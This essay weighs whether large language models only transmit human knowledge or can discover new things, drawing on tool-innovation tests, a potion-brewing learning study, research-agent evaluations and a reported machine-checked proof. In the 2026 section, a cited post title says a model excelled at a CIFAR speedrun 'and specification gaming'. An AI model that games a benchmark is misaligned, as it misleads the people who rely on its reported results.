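Gopnik thinks it is a mistake to treat a language model as a learner like a child. In *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (Science, 2025), Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues argue that large models, like writing, print and libraries, are a way for people to use what other people have found out. Someone who asks a chatbot for help with a job application, for example, is getting help from thousands of earlier applicants. They also compare a model to a market. A price sums up what thousands of buyers and sellers know, and people can act on it even though it leaves out nearly all the detail. A model sums up an enormous amount of writing in a similar way, and it can also rework that writing, for example by putting an ornate passage into plain language.

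People and other animals, by contrast, observe a changing world, build theories of it, revise them when the evidence changes, and set themselves new goals. Farrell and colleagues say that cultural technologies would be useless without agents who do this, because there would be nothing new to pass on. They accept that a machine could in principle do the same, but in March 2025 they thought all existing systems were very far from human ability. They expected large models to be least accurate in situations that were new or rare in their training data.

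When Gopnik defended this view on the podcast that October, the host, economist Tyler Cowen, objected that it ignored reasoning models. Developers train these models to work through a problem in writing before they answer. Cowen said they could already prove some theorems and could solve an economics problem he had just made up better than most economists. Gopnik replied that the models had picked up patterns of reasoning from text, much as a pupil learns the steps of multiplication. She compared them to a legal code, which contains more law than any lawyer knows but which nobody considers a lawyer. She said she would be impressed if a model designed experiments that told people something new about the world.

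Her description suits a model that has only had pretraining. It suits one that has also had reinforcement learning less well, because such a model can try a proof, find the mistake and try another, which a library can't do. Farrell and Shalizi still hold her view in *AI as Social Technology* (2026), where they call it a category error to see large models as self-motivated agents in the making. They may be right about motivation, but a system doesn't need motives of its own to discover something. If a model produces a proof that nobody has written down, it can't have acquired that proof by transmission, even if it acquired every technique in the proof that way.

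### Choosing a teapot to draw a circle

In 2023, Yiu and colleagues tested whether language models could go beyond the knowledge passed on in text. They asked 42 children aged three to seven, 30 adults and several language models how to do a job without the usual tool. For example, to draw a circle without a compass, participants could choose a ruler, a round-bottomed teapot or a stove. The researchers also asked which object went best with the missing tool. For the compass, the expected answer was the ruler.

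| Who chose | Object that goes with the tool | Object that would do the job |
|---|---|---|
| Adults | 85% | 96% |
| Children aged 3–7 | 88% | 85% |
| GPT-4 | 83% | 76% |
| GPT-3.5 | 73% | 59% |
| Claude (2023) | 70% | 58% |
| FLAN-T5 | 75% | 46% |
| text-davinci-003 | 60% | 9% |

The model text-davinci-003 chose the useful object only 9% of the time, while random guessing would have been right a third of the time. The model must therefore have been strongly biased toward another object, presumably the ruler. Yiu and colleagues concluded that learning from large amounts of language might not be enough for inventing with tools.

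Gjerde and colleagues point out that GPT-4 scored about 9 points below the children, who scored about 10 points below the adults, but nobody concluded that the children couldn't do the task. They wrote 20 harder problems, each with two misleading objects. For hammering in a nail, the right choice was a saucepan, and a screwdriver was one of the wrong ones. A hundred British adults averaged about 86%. GPT-4o, a 2024 model, scored about 12 points lower when it had to answer straight away, but it scored 85% when told to consider each object first. Much of the 2023 gap therefore came from the limits of those particular models and how they were questioned.

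Both tests were much easier than bending a pipe cleaner into a hook, because the answer was on the list. They show only whether a person or a model recognizes a useful object.

*Imitation versus Innovation*, a preprint of the 2023 paper, describes a second comparison in more detail. Four-year-olds experimented with a virtual blicket detector and worked out which blocks set it off. The researchers described the children's observations in words to GPT and two Google models, PaLM and LaMDA, which struggled to reach the same conclusions. The models had the same evidence as the children, so their difficulty was in drawing conclusions from it.

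### Choosing what to learn

The researchers in these studies chose the problems, whereas a child at play mostly chooses her own. Molinaro, August and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task*, compared how 175 people and five language models chose problems in a potion-brewing game. On each of 144 turns, the player chose one of six potions, guessed the two or four ingredients it needed, in order, and then found out whether the guess was right. Some recipes contained clues to others. The game ended with a surprise test on all six potions and two new ones. The researchers had not offered players any reward for learning more recipes.

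People brewed the right potion on 40% of turns during the game and 64% of the time in the test on the six potions they had practiced. They tended to learn one recipe after another and then go back over them. GPT-5 and Qwen3 did better than people during the game, but their scores dropped sharply in the test. These two models had mostly picked easy potions and kept repeating one they had already solved. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did badly throughout.

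Gemini 2.5 Pro had nearly perfect scores on the six practiced potions and came close to people on the new ones. It was also trained on human text, so such training doesn't prevent a model from exploring widely. But its 50 runs were much more alike than 50 people would have been. Many people tried ingredients in order, combining the first on the screen with the second, then the first with the third, and so on, but none of the models did this.

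The fifth model, Centaur, is the most interesting for the dispute over imitation because its developers had trained it on the results of psychology experiments to behave as people do in them. Yet it matched people poorly here and learned less than they did. Imitating people's choices in other experiments evidently didn't give it their way of deciding what to learn.

It is less clear that the other models lacked curiosity. A player who wants to succeed on as many turns as possible should keep brewing an easy potion, so GPT-5 may have been pursuing a different goal from the students. Molinaro and colleagues also ran GPT-5 with minimal reasoning. When they had it reason step by step, its test scores fell less, and it did about as well as people on the new potions. All five models are now at least a year old.

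### Going beyond human text in 2026

Models doing research have sometimes fallen back on what was common in their training text. In *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet*, Trehan and Chopra (2026) had language models attempt four machine learning papers from start to finish. Three attempts failed, and one recurring problem was a bias toward defaults from the training data. Sutton describes a similar problem among researchers who start from human knowledge. Newer models may be less prone to this bias. *fable is sota at cifar speedrun and specification gaming* describes a contest to train an image classifier as fast as possible. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 mostly adjusted existing settings, such as training length, while the later Claude Fable introduced new ideas.

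In November 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge and Anthropic's Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how the prime numbers are distributed. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, reports that the proof is 17 million lines long, in a language that lets a computer check every step, and that independent mathematicians verified it the next day. Claude started from human text, so starting there doesn't limit a system to what people already know. But Silver and Sutton doubted imitation only "in isolation", and Claude also had reinforcement learning, a way to check its steps, and a mathematician to work with. The proof also doesn't show that human text was necessary, because nobody has built an equally capable system without it.

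A computer can check every step of a proof, but much research has no such check. The newsletter post *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* lists a lack of creativity and judgment among agents' current limitations, and suggests that more targeted training might help. It is unclear whether human text causes the limitations, because there are no comparable agents trained without it. The post adds that even if developers overcome these limitations, a shortage of computing power or the need to collect data from real-world experiments could still slow progress. Silver and Sutton would expect the need for experiments, because they think new knowledge has to come from testing ideas against the world.
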